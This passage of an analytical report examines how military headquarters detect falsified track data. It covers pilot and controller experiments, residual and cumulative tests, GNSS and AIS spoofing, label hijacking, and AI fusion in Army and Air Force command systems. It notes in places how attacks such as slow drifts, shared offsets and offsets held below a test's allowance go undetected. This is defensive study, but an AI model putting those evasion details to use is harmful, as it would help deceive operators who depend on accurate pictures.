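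The pilots' behaviour was reasonable at first, because ignoring a real order may cause a collision, whereas obeying a false one wastes fuel and makes the flight less comfortable. But even when one person does both, correcting false data can take much longer than noticing it, because the procedure has no step for an alarm that the pilot disbelieves. Similarly, in June 1980, Strategic Air Command's crews stayed in their bombers long after NORAD had reported that there was no attack.

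A false warning of rising ground, sounded at about 500 feet just before landing, gave a more mixed result. Twenty pilots climbed away, as their training required, and ten landed. Seven of those ten had judged the warning false, and five of them said the good weather had made them confident enough to ignore it. Twelve of the 30 eventually switched the warning system off, and none of the 12 would have trusted it again on that flight. An attack meant only as a nuisance would therefore also have left these pilots without protection against real terrain.

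All the pilots knew they had volunteered for a study of cyberattacks, but not which systems would fail or when. They also flew alone and faced the three attacks in the same order. A crew on an ordinary flight would probably take longer to suspect false data, although a second pilot might help.

### What suspicion costs

*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons for caution about making people more suspicious to help them notice false data. Thirty-two Air Force officers controlled an unmanned ground vehicle through eight missions with the help of Sentinel, an automatic detector of cyberattacks. Sentinel missed an attack in some missions and raised a false alarm in others. *System-Aware Cybersecurity* (Beling, Horowitz and colleagues, 2016) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with a remote-controlled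 truck and settings that ranged from training in the United States to a conflict in the Middle East.

More suspicious officers performed worse on a measure that combined decision quality and decision time. Of the responses to false alarms, 95.3 per cent were highly desirable. When Sentinel missed an attack, the officers grew more suspicious, searched for more information and took longer. Of their responses to missed attacks, 17.2 per cent were less desirable, and the researchers classed 21.9 per cent as over-reliance on the detector. These percentages are consistent with 64 responses to each kind of error, or two missions per officer, which would make the counts 61, 11 and 14 respectively.

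A false alarm gives the officer a specific claim to check. If the vehicle is behaving normally, the officer can dismiss the alarm and carry on. When the detector misses an attack, the officer sees odd behaviour without an alarm and has to decide how much weight to give the lack of one, with no obvious point at which to stop looking.

Suspicion therefore lowers officers' scores partly because the scoring rewards speed. An officer who spends another minute checking loses marks even if the final decision is right. This is fair for a mission in which delay is dangerous, but it would be a poor way to score work on a target list that planners can check weeks before a strike.

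Speed doesn't explain everything, because Beling and colleagues also report that false alarms and missed attacks both increased as suspicion rose. Ordinary wariness should increase false alarms but reduce misses. If both rose, it is more likely that confusing missions caused both the suspicion and the mistakes. The researchers measured suspicion rather than assigning it at random, so the experiment can't show that making the same officer more suspicious would have led to worse decisions.

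The accounts also conflict on response time. Beling and colleagues report that it rose with suspicion, whereas Gay's doctoral dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, reports a negative correlation, which taken literally would mean that more suspicious officers answered faster. Gay may have scored time so that a higher number meant a quicker answer, which would remove the conflict.

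Gay found that an alert prompted officers to search more widely. What they found could make them suspicious, but the alert alone did not. Searching takes attention away from other work. In the flight-simulator experiment by Gontar and colleagues, pilots under attack reported a heavier workload and less trust, looked less at their basic flying instruments and flew worse. A warning of a possible attack seemed to reduce several of these effects, even though it was deliberately vague.

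According to Beling and colleagues, military drone crews at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada also asked how they would know that the Sentinel detector itself was not under attack, and whether they could call a cyber expert when something happened. A University of Virginia follow-up with drone pilots, *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), recommends an appropriate level of suspicion even without an alert. That is sensible, but nobody has measured what level is appropriate. The Duke results suggest that suspicion is least of a burden when people can settle the question with one quick comparison.

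### Air traffic controllers with only a screen

Radar controllers resemble headquarters staff more than pilots do, because they work from a display of distant aircraft. In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026) tested eight experienced Swedish controllers on false data in ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions, much as ships do over AIS. Some aircraft showed impossible changes of height or speed, some stopped in mid-air for a few seconds, and some had an exact duplicate. Others ignored instructions, turned without permission or sent a false identity code.

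Each controller had one practice run and two measured runs of 25 minutes. A correct identification within a minute earned 100 points, and slower ones earned less. Controllers lost 100 points for a wrong answer or for giving none within eight minutes. Every controller's final score was negative in both runs. The average rose from −391 to −199 after the controllers watched an animated video about the attacks, and seven of the eight improved.

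The negative scores overstate how badly the controllers did, because the researchers multiplied each penalty by the detection rate for that type of attack and each reward by one minus that rate. Suppose the controllers catch eight of ten duplicate aircraft immediately. Each catch earns 20 points and each miss loses 80, so the total is zero, and any slower answer makes it negative. If the detection rates came from the same runs, the group could not have averaged more than zero, however well it did.

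The researchers divided each total score by the number of attacks, so missed attacks alone could not have produced an average below −100. Unless the published description omits a step, the controllers must also have made many wrong guesses. In a real control room, each wrong guess might mean treating a genuine aircraft as false, which could be more dangerous than treating a false aircraft as genuine.

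The controllers' sense of how well they understood the situation was unreliable. After the first measured run, they rated their awareness above 4 on a scale of 0 to 6, but their confidence in having identified the malicious aircraft was only 1 out of 4. The later improvement may have come as much from practice as from the video, since there was no comparison group. The controllers were also working with an unfamiliar airport and typing instructions they would normally give by radio. One said the equipment at work could help distinguish a pilot's error from an attack.

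### What carries over to a headquarters

Of these results, the response times apply least to a headquarters. The student pilots had a true map in front of them, the airline pilots could see the runway lights, and the drone operators had a camera. An officer at a headquarters has to ask somebody else for such evidence, which can take minutes or hours, and will ask only if the question seems worth asking. The 46.7 seconds from the Embry-Riddle experiment is therefore no basis for estimating how long a headquarters would take to respond.

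Watch officers probably share pilots' tendency to blame equipment, and it may do more harm in their work. A pilot with a faulty instrument can switch to another one. A watch officer who decides that a destroyer has a bad data link may report the fault and wait for a technician, while the destroyer's other tracks stay on the map. It would help to check what else came from the same source, which the officer can do before anyone knows whether the cause is a fault or an enemy.

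Laboratory accuracy figures also look better than they would in a headquarters, because false data is so common in experiments. Even if staff judged alerts as accurately as the Duke participants, who caught 78 per cent of real attacks and dismissed 84 per cent of false alarms, the value of their judgement would depend on the proportion of alerts that were real.

| Real attacks per 1,000 alerts | Attacks recognised | False alarms taken for attacks | Chance that a suspected attack is real |
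|---|---|---|---|
| 533, as at Duke | 416 | 75 | 85% |
| 100 | 78 | 144 | 35% |
| 10 | 8 | 158 | 5% |

In the last row, staff who acted on every suspicion would reject good data about twenty times for each attack they caught. They would probably learn to dismiss most alerts, and so act on fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. Checking the data a second time against a separate source would help more than just telling staff to be vigilant.

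Headquarters staff also work in teams, whereas nearly everyone in these experiments decided alone. A colleague may spot an error, but adds little if they see only the same display. The test sessions lasted half an hour or less, with something wrong every few minutes, while a watch officer may go months without seeing a deliberately falsified track. One of the Swedish controllers said it was hard to stay alert at work for events that almost never happen.

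## Automatic checks on shared tracks and what they miss

A computer can test every report on every track, including the one false report in months that a watch officer might overlook. The usual test measures how far a new report is from its expected position. It catches a sudden jump within seconds but can take minutes or hours to catch a slow drift. If two sources share the same false position, comparing them won't reveal the error.

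### How the test works

Engineers call the difference between a new report and the tracking software's prediction the residual, or the innovation. A residual of 300 m is unremarkable for a sensor that is often 200 m out and alarming for one accurate to 10 m, so the software scales it by the expected error:

d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

Here ν (the Greek letter nu) is the residual, written as a column of numbers such as metres east and metres north, and νᵀ is the same numbers written as a row. S is the covariance matrix of the residual. It lists the expected squared error in each direction and how strongly the errors in different directions go together. S⁻¹ is the inverse of S, so multiplying by it works like dividing by the expected squared error. When the east and north errors are unrelated, the formula becomes:

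d² = (east difference)² ÷ (expected squared east error) + (north difference)² ÷ (expected squared north error)

According to the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), S combines the prediction's uncertainty with the sensor's error. When the same formula is used to compare two sources that report the same object, S is the sum of their expected squared errors, provided that the errors are independent.

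If nothing is wrong and the errors follow a bell curve, d² follows a chi-square distribution. For a two-dimensional position, d² then exceeds −2 ln p by chance with probability p. Setting p at 1 per cent gives a threshold of 9.21, and the software flags any report whose d² exceeds it.

Some systems also use fixed limits on what is physically reasonable. *Research on ADS-B Position Verification* (2022), a paper for the UN aviation agency ICAO, describes a simulation of false aircraft broadcasts in which positions jumped by 13.7 nautical miles. The decoding rules rejected them because the limit was 6 nautical miles. Aireon, a company that collects these broadcasts by satellite, lists other signs of interference, including broken tracks, duplicate aircraft addresses and impossible manoeuvres. Fixed limits like these produce few false alarms, but they catch only gross errors.

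### A jump, a drift and a thousand tracks

Suppose two independent sources report the same ship, each with a typical error of 50 m per axis. The expected squared error of the difference, S, is 50² + 50² = 5,000 m² per axis. If one source suddenly jumps 500 m east, d² is 500² ÷ 5,000 = 50. That is far above the threshold of 9.21, so the software flags the jump at the next comparison.

Now suppose the false position drifts away at 1 m/s. Ignoring random noise, d² reaches 9.21 when the gap is about 215 m, which takes about 215 seconds. In practice, noise sometimes adds to the gap, so the first flag would usually come sooner, but a flag triggered with the help of noise is hard to tell from a false alarm.

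False alarms are the main reason not to use such a low threshold. A headquarters with 1,000 tracks that tests each one every 10 seconds runs 360,000 tests an hour. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it gets 3,600 false alarms an hour when nothing is wrong. If each took a minute to check, 60 people would have to work without a break.

To cut the false alarms to one an hour, p must fall to 1 in 360,000, which raises the threshold to about 25.6. The drift must then reach about 358 m, so the delay grows to about 358 seconds. Cutting false alarms by a factor of 3,600 lengthens the delay by only about two-thirds. These figures hold only if the errors follow a bell curve. Real sensors produce large errors more often than a bell curve would give, so the stricter threshold would probably still produce more than one false alarm an hour.

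In the 2013 yacht test, the false position drifted at 0.5 m/s until it was 200 m from the true one, and then at 2 m/s. By the same arithmetic, if it had been compared with a second source like the one in this example, d² would have been 8 at the end of the slow stage, just below even the looser threshold. The stricter threshold would have flagged the yacht about 8 minutes into the 11-minute deception.

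### Adding up small differences

A single test discards useful information, because it treats a small difference that always points east in the same way as one that points in a new direction each time. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

Cₙ is the total after the nth report, and zₙ is the new difference in one direction divided by its expected error. The software subtracts a small allowance, k, each time so that ordinary noise doesn't build up, and the total never falls below zero. The software raises an alarm when the total exceeds a chosen level, h.

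*A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (Baweja, 2026) gives the cumulative test's delay for a constant difference z as h ÷ (z − k) reports, rounded down, plus one. In the example above, the expected error of the difference is about 71 m, so a constant offset of 71 m makes z equal to 1. The single test gives d² = 1 and, apart from noise, never flags the offset. With k at 0.5 and h at 12.3, the cumulative test raises an alarm after 25 reports, or 250 seconds.

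By a standard approximation, those settings also give about one false alarm an hour across 1,000 tracks, counting separate totals for north, south, east and west, so the two tests can be compared at the same false-alarm rate, again ignoring noise in the drift itself.

| Speed of drift | Single test, threshold 25.6 | Cumulative test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | About 6 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| 0.1 m/s | About 60 minutes | About 13 minutes |

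The cumulative test improves detection most for slow drifts, but its total never grows if z stays at or below k. With these settings, an attacker could hold a ship's reported position 35 m off indefinitely without triggering the test.

Harmless errors can persist too. If a radar's north alignment is off by 0.0005 radians, it places an aircraft 150 km away about 75 m to one side. The cumulative test would raise an alarm in under four minutes, although nobody had falsified anything. Engineers therefore measure such steady errors and subtract them, which makes the alarms usable. But a computer that keeps updating the correction may gradually subtract a slow deception as well.

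Another check examines a fixed window of recent reports. *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026) tests this on mobile-phone networks, whose base stations take their time from satellites. Over a five-minute window, the detector caught more than 95 per cent of attacks that shifted the clock by at least 0.5 nanoseconds per second, with a false-positive rate of 0.8 to 0.9 per cent. It usually missed attacks that shifted the clock by 0.1 nanoseconds per second, because they moved it only 30 nanoseconds in the window, barely more than the noise.

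A longer window would help with slow attacks but would delay the response to sudden ones. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, compared a window test with a cumulative one on a simulated pendulum balanced on a moving cart and found that the two performed about equally well. Raising the threshold reduced false alarms but sharply increased missed attacks when the sensors were noisy. Their window test subtracts the latest residual from the average over the window, so an error that has stayed constant for the whole window cancels out. They leave for later work the case of attackers who deliberately stay below the threshold.

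### When the prediction follows the false data

The drift example compared two separate sources. A tracker that only compares a source's reports with its own predictions is much worse at detecting drift, because each false report changes the next prediction.

The simple tracker from the first section moves its estimate halfway towards each new report. If the false position drifts 10 m between reports, the residual settles at 20 m. With S at 5,000 m², d² then stays at 0.08, however far the track moves from the real ship. A tracker that also estimates speed is even worse at detecting the drift, because it soon includes the drift in its estimate of the ship's motion.

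Baweja found the same weakness in a recording of real spoofing. At a test event in Norway in 2024, organisers transmitted false satellite signals to commercial receivers. One receiver's time was off by about 1.01 milliseconds while it reported an accuracy of 51 nanoseconds or better, so the actual error was about 20,000 times the reported one. The receiver's position hardly moved, so a position check would not have detected the spoofing.

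Baweja applied a cumulative test that compared the received time with the receiver's own clock, but it raised an alarm only after the error had reached about 993 microseconds, nearly its full size. The satellite signal continuously corrected that clock, so the clock had followed the false time. A check that compared the satellites with one another did better, crossing its alarm level about 17 minutes into the recording, some four minutes before the spoofer had full control. It worked because the false signals did not agree perfectly, and a more precise spoofer might have left less disagreement.

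The false accuracy figure also affects systems beyond the receiver. Fusion software often takes a source's stated accuracy as its expected error. If a source wrongly reports high accuracy, the software gives its false data more weight than the true data in the combined estimate.

The threshold can also hide evidence. Tracking software usually discards reports that exceed it, assuming they are noise or belong to another object. If a false signal has slowly pulled a track away from an aircraft, the software may start to reject the genuine radar detections. Barak Or's *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that statistics drawn only from accepted reports look too good even when nothing is wrong. With a 1 per cent threshold in two dimensions, the average d² falls only from 2 to about 1.9. If the software also picks the nearer of two equally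 plausible reports, the average falls to about 1. A supervisor who uses accepted reports to check the picture would do better to count the rejected ones too.

### When both sources share the false position

Suppose a false satellite signal shifts two sources by the same amount, b. The comparison becomes:

(true position + b + first error) − (true position + b + second error) = first error − second error

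The shift b cancels, so d² looks like ordinary noise and the test doesn't flag it, whether b is 10 m or 10 km. Lowering the threshold adds false alarms without making the shared error easier to detect.

*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) tested position checks on simulated drones that measure the distances between one another by radio. Each pair compares its measured distance with the distance between its two satellite-derived positions. When a false signal moved every position by the same slowly growing amount, the existing checks did about as well as guessing. In 20 runs with eight drones, the satellite-derived positions drifted about 10.1 m from the truth, and the autopilots' built-in alarms never went off.

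A separate monitor, which smoothed each drone's residuals over time, detected the drift in all 20 attack runs at each speed from 2 to 20 cm/s. It worked because the drones' motion sensors don't depend on satellites. But it raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack, and at 0.5 cm/s it caught only one attack in ten. An operator can learn from such an alarm that something is wrong, but not where the drones are.

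Recovering the true positions required an outside reference, such as a camera that recognised landmarks, on four of the eight drones. Software then used the measured distances to work out where the other four were, with a typical error of 0.39 m. The method still worked when a quarter of the drones with references had false ones, but failed when half did.

The outside reference also has errors, and the faster it drifts, the faster an attack must be before the reference can reveal it. In Park and Yoo's simulations, the slowest detectable attack was about 2.66 times the reference's drift speed, plus 1.3 cm/s. A camera-based position that drifts by 1 cm/s could therefore hide any attack slower than about 4 cm/s.

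Raw signals can reveal spoofing that is not visible in the calculated positions. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026) considers false transmitters a few kilometres away. Real satellites are so distant that their signals reach a small group of drones as almost flat waves. A wave from a transmitter 5 km away is slightly curved, so it travels about 20 cm farther to reach a drone 45 m from the centre of the group than a flat wave would. The attacker can delay the whole signal but cannot remove this curvature.

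In simulations with 16 drones, a test for this curvature detected the attack in 13 to 60 per cent of ten-second windows during straight flight. If the windows were independent, detection would take between 17 and 77 seconds on average. With precise receivers, the test detected the attack in every window while the group was turning. A position-based check proposed earlier detected it in at most 5 per cent of windows. Nobody has yet tried the curvature test on real drones. It also needs raw measurements from every receiver, whereas a common operational picture normally contains only calculated positions.

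An aircraft's broadcast position can be checked independently by comparing when the radio signal reaches different receivers. These arrival times depend on where the aircraft really is, even if the position it broadcasts is false. Aireon's *Independent Position Validation* (2024) describes a commercial service that combines the time differences with the aircraft's motion to build a separate reference track. The service then reports whether the broadcast position lies within a radius that the customer chooses.

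Partly shared errors weaken the test but don't disable it. Suppose each source has a 50 m error, of which 40 m comes from a common cause and 30 m is its own (40² + 30² = 50²). The common part cancels in the comparison, so the true value of S is 1,800 m² rather than 5,000 m². Software that assumes independent errors doesn't flag a gap until it reaches 215 m, although 129 m would justify a flag.

### False reports in a network of trackers

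In some networks, each unit, or node, makes its own estimate instead of relying on a central computer to combine the reports. It repeatedly adjusts this estimate towards its neighbours' estimates until they roughly agree, a method called consensus tracking. A false report that enters one node's estimate can spread to all the others.

*Resilient Consensus-Based Target Tracking under False Data Injection Attacks in Multi-Agent Networks* (Ghods and Doostmohammadian, 2025) adds a residual test to such a network. If a node's measurement is too far from its prediction, the node uses only the prediction for that step. In one simulation, two nodes began to receive large false measurements partway through. The test identified both nodes, and the network kept tracking accurately.

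In a harder simulation, half the nodes received false data of varying size. The test cut the average squared error by about 65 per cent compared with the same network without the test, or about 41 per cent in typical error. It reliably caught large and medium falsifications but missed some small ones close to the threshold. The test relies on most nodes being honest, and this simulation went slightly beyond that limit.

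The tests covered sudden falsifications but not slow drifts, which the threshold's design suggests would be harder to detect. The threshold rises when the nodes disagree, so false data that gets through and makes their estimates diverge also makes the test less strict. As published, the formula also adds to the error bound at every step and never reduces it. Unless the program resets the bound, a long-running network would accept larger and larger errors.

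After a bad node is identified, the estimate may still need repair because the node's false data may already have corrupted it. *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (2026) simulates four agents that find a target and then receive false data through one of them. As their shared estimate spreads out, the software stops using that agent's measurements, marks out an area that should still contain the target, and sends the unaffected agents there to find it again.

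### When a false track takes over an identity

A track's position can be accurate while its label is wrong. *Label Hijacking in Track Consensus-Based Distributed Multi-Target Tracking* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2026) shows how an attacker could deliberately cause an error like the accidental track swaps described in the first section. For a common operational picture, the danger is that a hostile aircraft inherits a friendly label.

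One simulation had three sensors in a row, two real objects and an attacker who controlled the middle sensor's messages. The software treated two tracks as the same object if they came close enough, and it kept the older track's label. A false track stayed near the first object until the other two sensors lost sight of that object. The false track kept the object's label, which later passed to the second object. When the first object reappeared, the network gave it a new label.

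The identity transfer was shown in a single run. Over 100 runs, the false track also made the network's position estimates clearly less accurate. The false track worked both when it moved smoothly and when it made an impossible leap, because the software matched tracks by distance and did not check whether an object could have moved that way.

A speed limit would catch a sudden leap in a track's position but not a smooth change. Another weakness is that two tracks needed to be close for only a moment to be matched. Requiring them to agree over most of their recent history would make a takeover harder but would also slow the matching of genuine tracks.

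The software could also withdraw an object's identity once no other sensor has seen it for some time, and require a fresh identification when it reappears. That would remove the opening the attacker used, but it could also lead to friendly aircraft being fired on. USS Gettysburg fired on friendly jets that had probably lost their friendly label after a gap in radar coverage. If identification equipment is unreliable, dropping old labels can be more dangerous than keeping them. A safer display might keep the old label but mark it as unconfirmed and show when a sensor last verified it.

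### Two trackers given the same false detections

The tracking method affects which false data does the most damage. *SpoofTrackBench* (Le and Le, 2025) compared two methods on simulated radar detections of drones. Global nearest neighbour (GNN) assigns each detection to the track it fits best, while joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) uses a weighted average of all plausible detections. If a real and a false detection 100 m apart seem equally likely, JPDA places the object halfway between them, while GNN picks one and is either right or off by 100 m.

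There were three kinds of false detection. Drift moves detections gradually away from the object, ghosts match no object, and mirror detections reflect the object's real path across a line. The table gives the resulting error in metres.

| Tracker | Drift | Ghost | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 77.10 | 66.25 | 72.10 |
| JPDA | 66.10 | 77.05 | 75.38 |

GNN did better against ghosts and JPDA against drift, by about 11 m in each case. The explanation for ghosts is plausible, because JPDA's averaging lets every nearby false detection pull the track. But the paper gives one figure for each combination with no measure of spread, so the differences could be due to chance. It also gives no comparable error for either tracker without false data, so readers can't tell how much of the 66 to 77 m error the falsification caused. In places the paper uses "GNN" to mean a graph neural network, a kind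 of machine learning, so it is unclear which method produced the GNN results.

Errors of this size would be hard to catch by comparing sources. In the earlier example of two sources with 50 m errors, a gap of 77 m gives a d² of about 1.2, far below either threshold.

### What a signature proves

A valid digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are true. The patrol boat in the first section would sign its false position with its genuine key, and every recipient would correctly verify the signature.

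Signatures stop some of the attacks described above. In the simulation by Calatrava and colleagues, the attacker controlled the middle sensor's communications and replaced its tracks with false ones. If the sensor had signed its tracks before they reached the attacker, the other nodes could have rejected the replacements. If the attacker had instead taken over the sensor's own computer or deceived its radar, the false tracks would still have carried valid signatures.

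The simulated network already attached the sending node's name to every label. This did not help, because the honest nodes had no data on where the other sensors could see, and so could not check whether the sender had really observed the object. If each node had its neighbours' coverage, it could at least flag a report of an object hidden from the sender by a hill or beyond the sender's radar range.

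A radio transmitter can also be recognised from small peculiarities of its hardware. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) adds up this evidence over many messages to test whether a ship's transmitter matches the identity it claims, which could expose a sender using another ship's identity. However, the method's guaranteed limit on false alarms did not hold across recordings from different days. A message can also give the wrong position even when the radio fingerprint matches the ship.

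Provenance labels record the history of the data, ideally including what each sensor relied on for its own position. They can show that two apparently separate reports came from the same destroyer, or that both depend on satellite navigation. The software can then stop treating the reports as independent, which corrects the value of S and prevents a repeated report from counting as confirmation. Labels can be false, so they need signatures, but a signature proves only who made the label. A pattern in extra data inside the messages exposed the invented warship voyages of 2020 and 2021. A system that kept only position and name would have discarded that data.

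Provenance is most useful once someone knows that a source is bad. If a destroyer's satellite position turns out to have been false since 02:00, software can list every track that has used the ship's reports since then and warn the people who received those tracks. Removing the false data is harder because each estimate depends on the ones before it. The computer has to go back to 02:00 and recalculate the tracks without the destroyer's reports, which it can do only if it kept the original reports.

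## How AI in sensor fusion changes the time to notice

An AI system that fuses sensor data can compare each track with more evidence than a watch staff has time to read. It can also settle conflicts between sources wrongly before anyone sees them, and then send the same error to every headquarters. Whether AI shortens or lengthens the time to notice a false picture depends mostly on how many checks don't rely on the system's output.

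### What AI does in current command systems

The US Army is building Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to replace separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with one shared set of data. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes its four layers. Radios and satellite links move the information, an infrastructure layer stores it, a data layer gives every application a common source, and the applications show it to soldiers. The Army expects the data layer to share tactical information through "analytic, artificial intelligence, or machine-learning services". The common operating picture, one of NGC2's main features, was still in development in August 2026.

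An error in the data layer can reach every application that draws on it. In June 2026 the Army chose a single baseline for this layer, according to MeriTalk's *Army Taps Anduril to Lead Data Layer for NGC2*. The defence company Anduril leads the work with Palantir, which also makes Maven. Raft supplies tools that convert data between formats.

In July the 4th Infantry Division took NGC2 into a simulated battle at Fort Irwin, California. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors behind one interface, and soldiers carrying tablets that showed friendly forces in real time. The Army then gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the system, starting with the I Corps headquarters (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The tentative goal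 is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

Air defenders have a similar system called Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2). The U.S. Air Force says CBC2 fuses more than 750 radar feeds in one interface and lets operators create machine-generated courses of action. WADS, the air defence sector for the western United States, says AI and machine learning help its staff follow the situation in detail. NORAD also uses CBC2, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SciTec selected to provide data fusion backbone*.

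These descriptions rarely separate the steps that use machine learning from those that use conventional tracking software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a more specific list of what military AI can do, including identifying friendly and enemy forces, detecting patterns and proposing courses of action. Language models can also condense written reports. When one system does several of these jobs in sequence, an early mistake can look more certain at each step. For example, a wrong match between two tracks can become a "hostile" label, then a sentence in a summary, then a proposed strike.

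### The Army's security memo and its reply

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo that recommended treating an early NGC2 prototype as "very high risk", according to Reuters' *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army* (2025). Any authorised user could open any application or data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran outside applications the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws awaiting assessment.

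The memo was about security, but the missing log would also slow anyone trying to correct a false picture. Suppose the map shows a bridge as intact and a patrol finds it destroyed. Without a log of who last changed the entry and who has opened it since, the staff can't tell a typing mistake from a software fault or an intruder, and they don't know whom to warn. Chiulli also feared that an adversary might gain "persistent undetectable access". An intruder with access to the data layer could alter a track after the original sensor report had passed every test.

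Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, replied that his staff had quickly helped the vendor sort through the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). The published parts of the reply do not mention logging. Another complaint in the memo was a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

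Axios reports that by the summer of 2026 the Army was scanning the code of every application before admitting it. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and quarantined it automatically. These measures protect the picture from software that misbehaves, but the monitoring tools would not detect an application that runs normally while passing on a false position.

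### When the disagreement never reaches the screen

A discrepancy has to be visible before anyone can notice a false picture. Suppose a radar detects a ship 4 km from the position in the ship's AIS broadcast. A simple display might show two symbols, which gives the watch a reason to investigate. Software that aims for one clean track per ship may instead pick the source it rates higher, or place the ship somewhere between the two, so the watch sees a single symbol with no sign of the discrepancy.

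Conventional trackers can do this too, but machine learning makes the result harder to question because the weight it gives each source may not follow any rule an officer could look up.

The design of the system affects the time to notice more than whether it uses AI. Le and Le propose an AI-based fusion centre that discards malformed records and fills in missing time steps, either of which could hide a failing data link or the start of an attack. But their design also keeps a tag on each record showing which sensor produced it, and warns when sensors disagree, for example when a suspicious radar detection has no supporting aircraft broadcast.

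AI has the best chance of shortening the delay at this point, because it can compare far more sources than people can. The 750 radar feeds in CBC2 make about 281,000 possible pairs. Most pairs don't cover the same sky, but if only 1 per cent did, a person spending a minute on each would need 47 hours to compare them all once, whereas a computer can repeat the comparison every few seconds.

Ordinary residual tests can compare two positions without AI. AI is more useful for comparing sources of different kinds. For example, a language model could flag the conflict between a patrol's report that a bridge has collapsed and a map that shows a convoy crossing it. An officer could notice the same conflict, but only after reading the report and looking at that part of the map. In a busy headquarters, the person who reads the report and the person who watches the map may never speak to each other.

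### Fewer people looking

A visible discrepancy helps only once somebody looks at it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias leads people both to act on a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems it fails to flag. Its strength varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

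More accurate AI can make people less likely to catch its remaining errors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking less is a sensible use of limited attention, since an officer who has checked a thousand correct tracks has little reason to check the next one. But it means there can be fewer false tracks while each one goes unnoticed for longer.

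During the exercise at Fort Irwin, Axios found that some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. The whiteboards were an independent check if soldiers updated them from voice radio, but not if they copied them from the tablets. As soldiers come to trust the tablets, they will probably stop drawing maps by hand, without anyone deciding that the unit no longer needs a second source.

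A common data layer can remove another check. In June 1980 the false missile counts differed between command posts, which helped officers recognise a fault. A common data layer prevents such mismatches. Staffs save time when the data are correct because they don't have to reconcile their maps, but when the data are wrong, an officer who telephones another headquarters will hear the same error.

For a while, the Army had two systems it could compare, because the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions were testing software from rival teams led by Anduril and Lockheed Martin. Giving both systems the same sensor reports and comparing the results can expose a fusion error in either one, but not an error in the reports themselves. Running both permanently would cost more and bring back some of the confusion that NGC2 is supposed to end.

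### Podvig's argument from 1980

Someone who notices a discrepancy must still judge which source is wrong. Pavel Podvig uses the false warnings of 1980 to argue that keeping a human in the loop guarantees very little. The duty officers could see that the satellites and radars had detected no attack, yet crews still went to their bombers because a display showed random numbers. Podvig asks what would happen if the display showed a sophisticated AI system's assessment instead. Calling NORAD might not settle the matter, because NORAD might not know how the system had reached its assessment.

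NORAD could not explain the false missile counts in 1980 either, but it could report that its satellites and radars had detected no missiles. Officers could dismiss an unexplained AI assessment in the same way if they still had direct access to the sensor data.

Podvig's argument is stronger where AI does more than count missiles. An AI system might infer an attack from many faint signs, such as unusual radio traffic and lorries leaving a depot, none of which would look like an attack on its own. A report that no sensor has detected a launch would then not contradict the warning. An AI assessment is also likely to be coherent even when it is wrong, unlike the absurd false counts of 1980.

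But Podvig suspects that the technology matters less than the design of the network and the assumptions behind it. Officers whose procedures are based on the assumption that an attack could come at any minute will act on doubtful evidence whether it comes from a faulty chip or a neural network.

### How often people reject wrong AI advice

Recent experiments have measured how often people override an AI system when it is wrong. The closest to sensor fusion is *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), which asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. An AI model had assessed each car three times, from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined verdict and others saw all three. The AI judged 75 per cent of the cars correctly, and it was no more accurate when the photographs and specifications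 led to the same verdict.

People caught fewer errors when they could see the separate verdicts. Participants who saw all three overrode the combined verdict 35.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong, against 41.9 per cent for those who saw only the combined verdict. Those who saw all three also followed correct advice more often, 74.7 per cent of the time against 69.8. Agreement between the verdicts made people more willing to accept the advice, but disagreement had no measurable effect on their decisions.

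This result doesn't mean that a headquarters should hide its sources. The researchers deliberately made agreement uninformative, whereas a conflict between a radar position and a satellite position is usually a sign that something is wrong. All three verdicts also came from the same model, so their agreement was weak evidence, as it is when two screens display the same destroyer's report. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what that implies about reliability. This would suit a crowded map, because the hundreds of tracks on which the sensors agree would need no extra marking.

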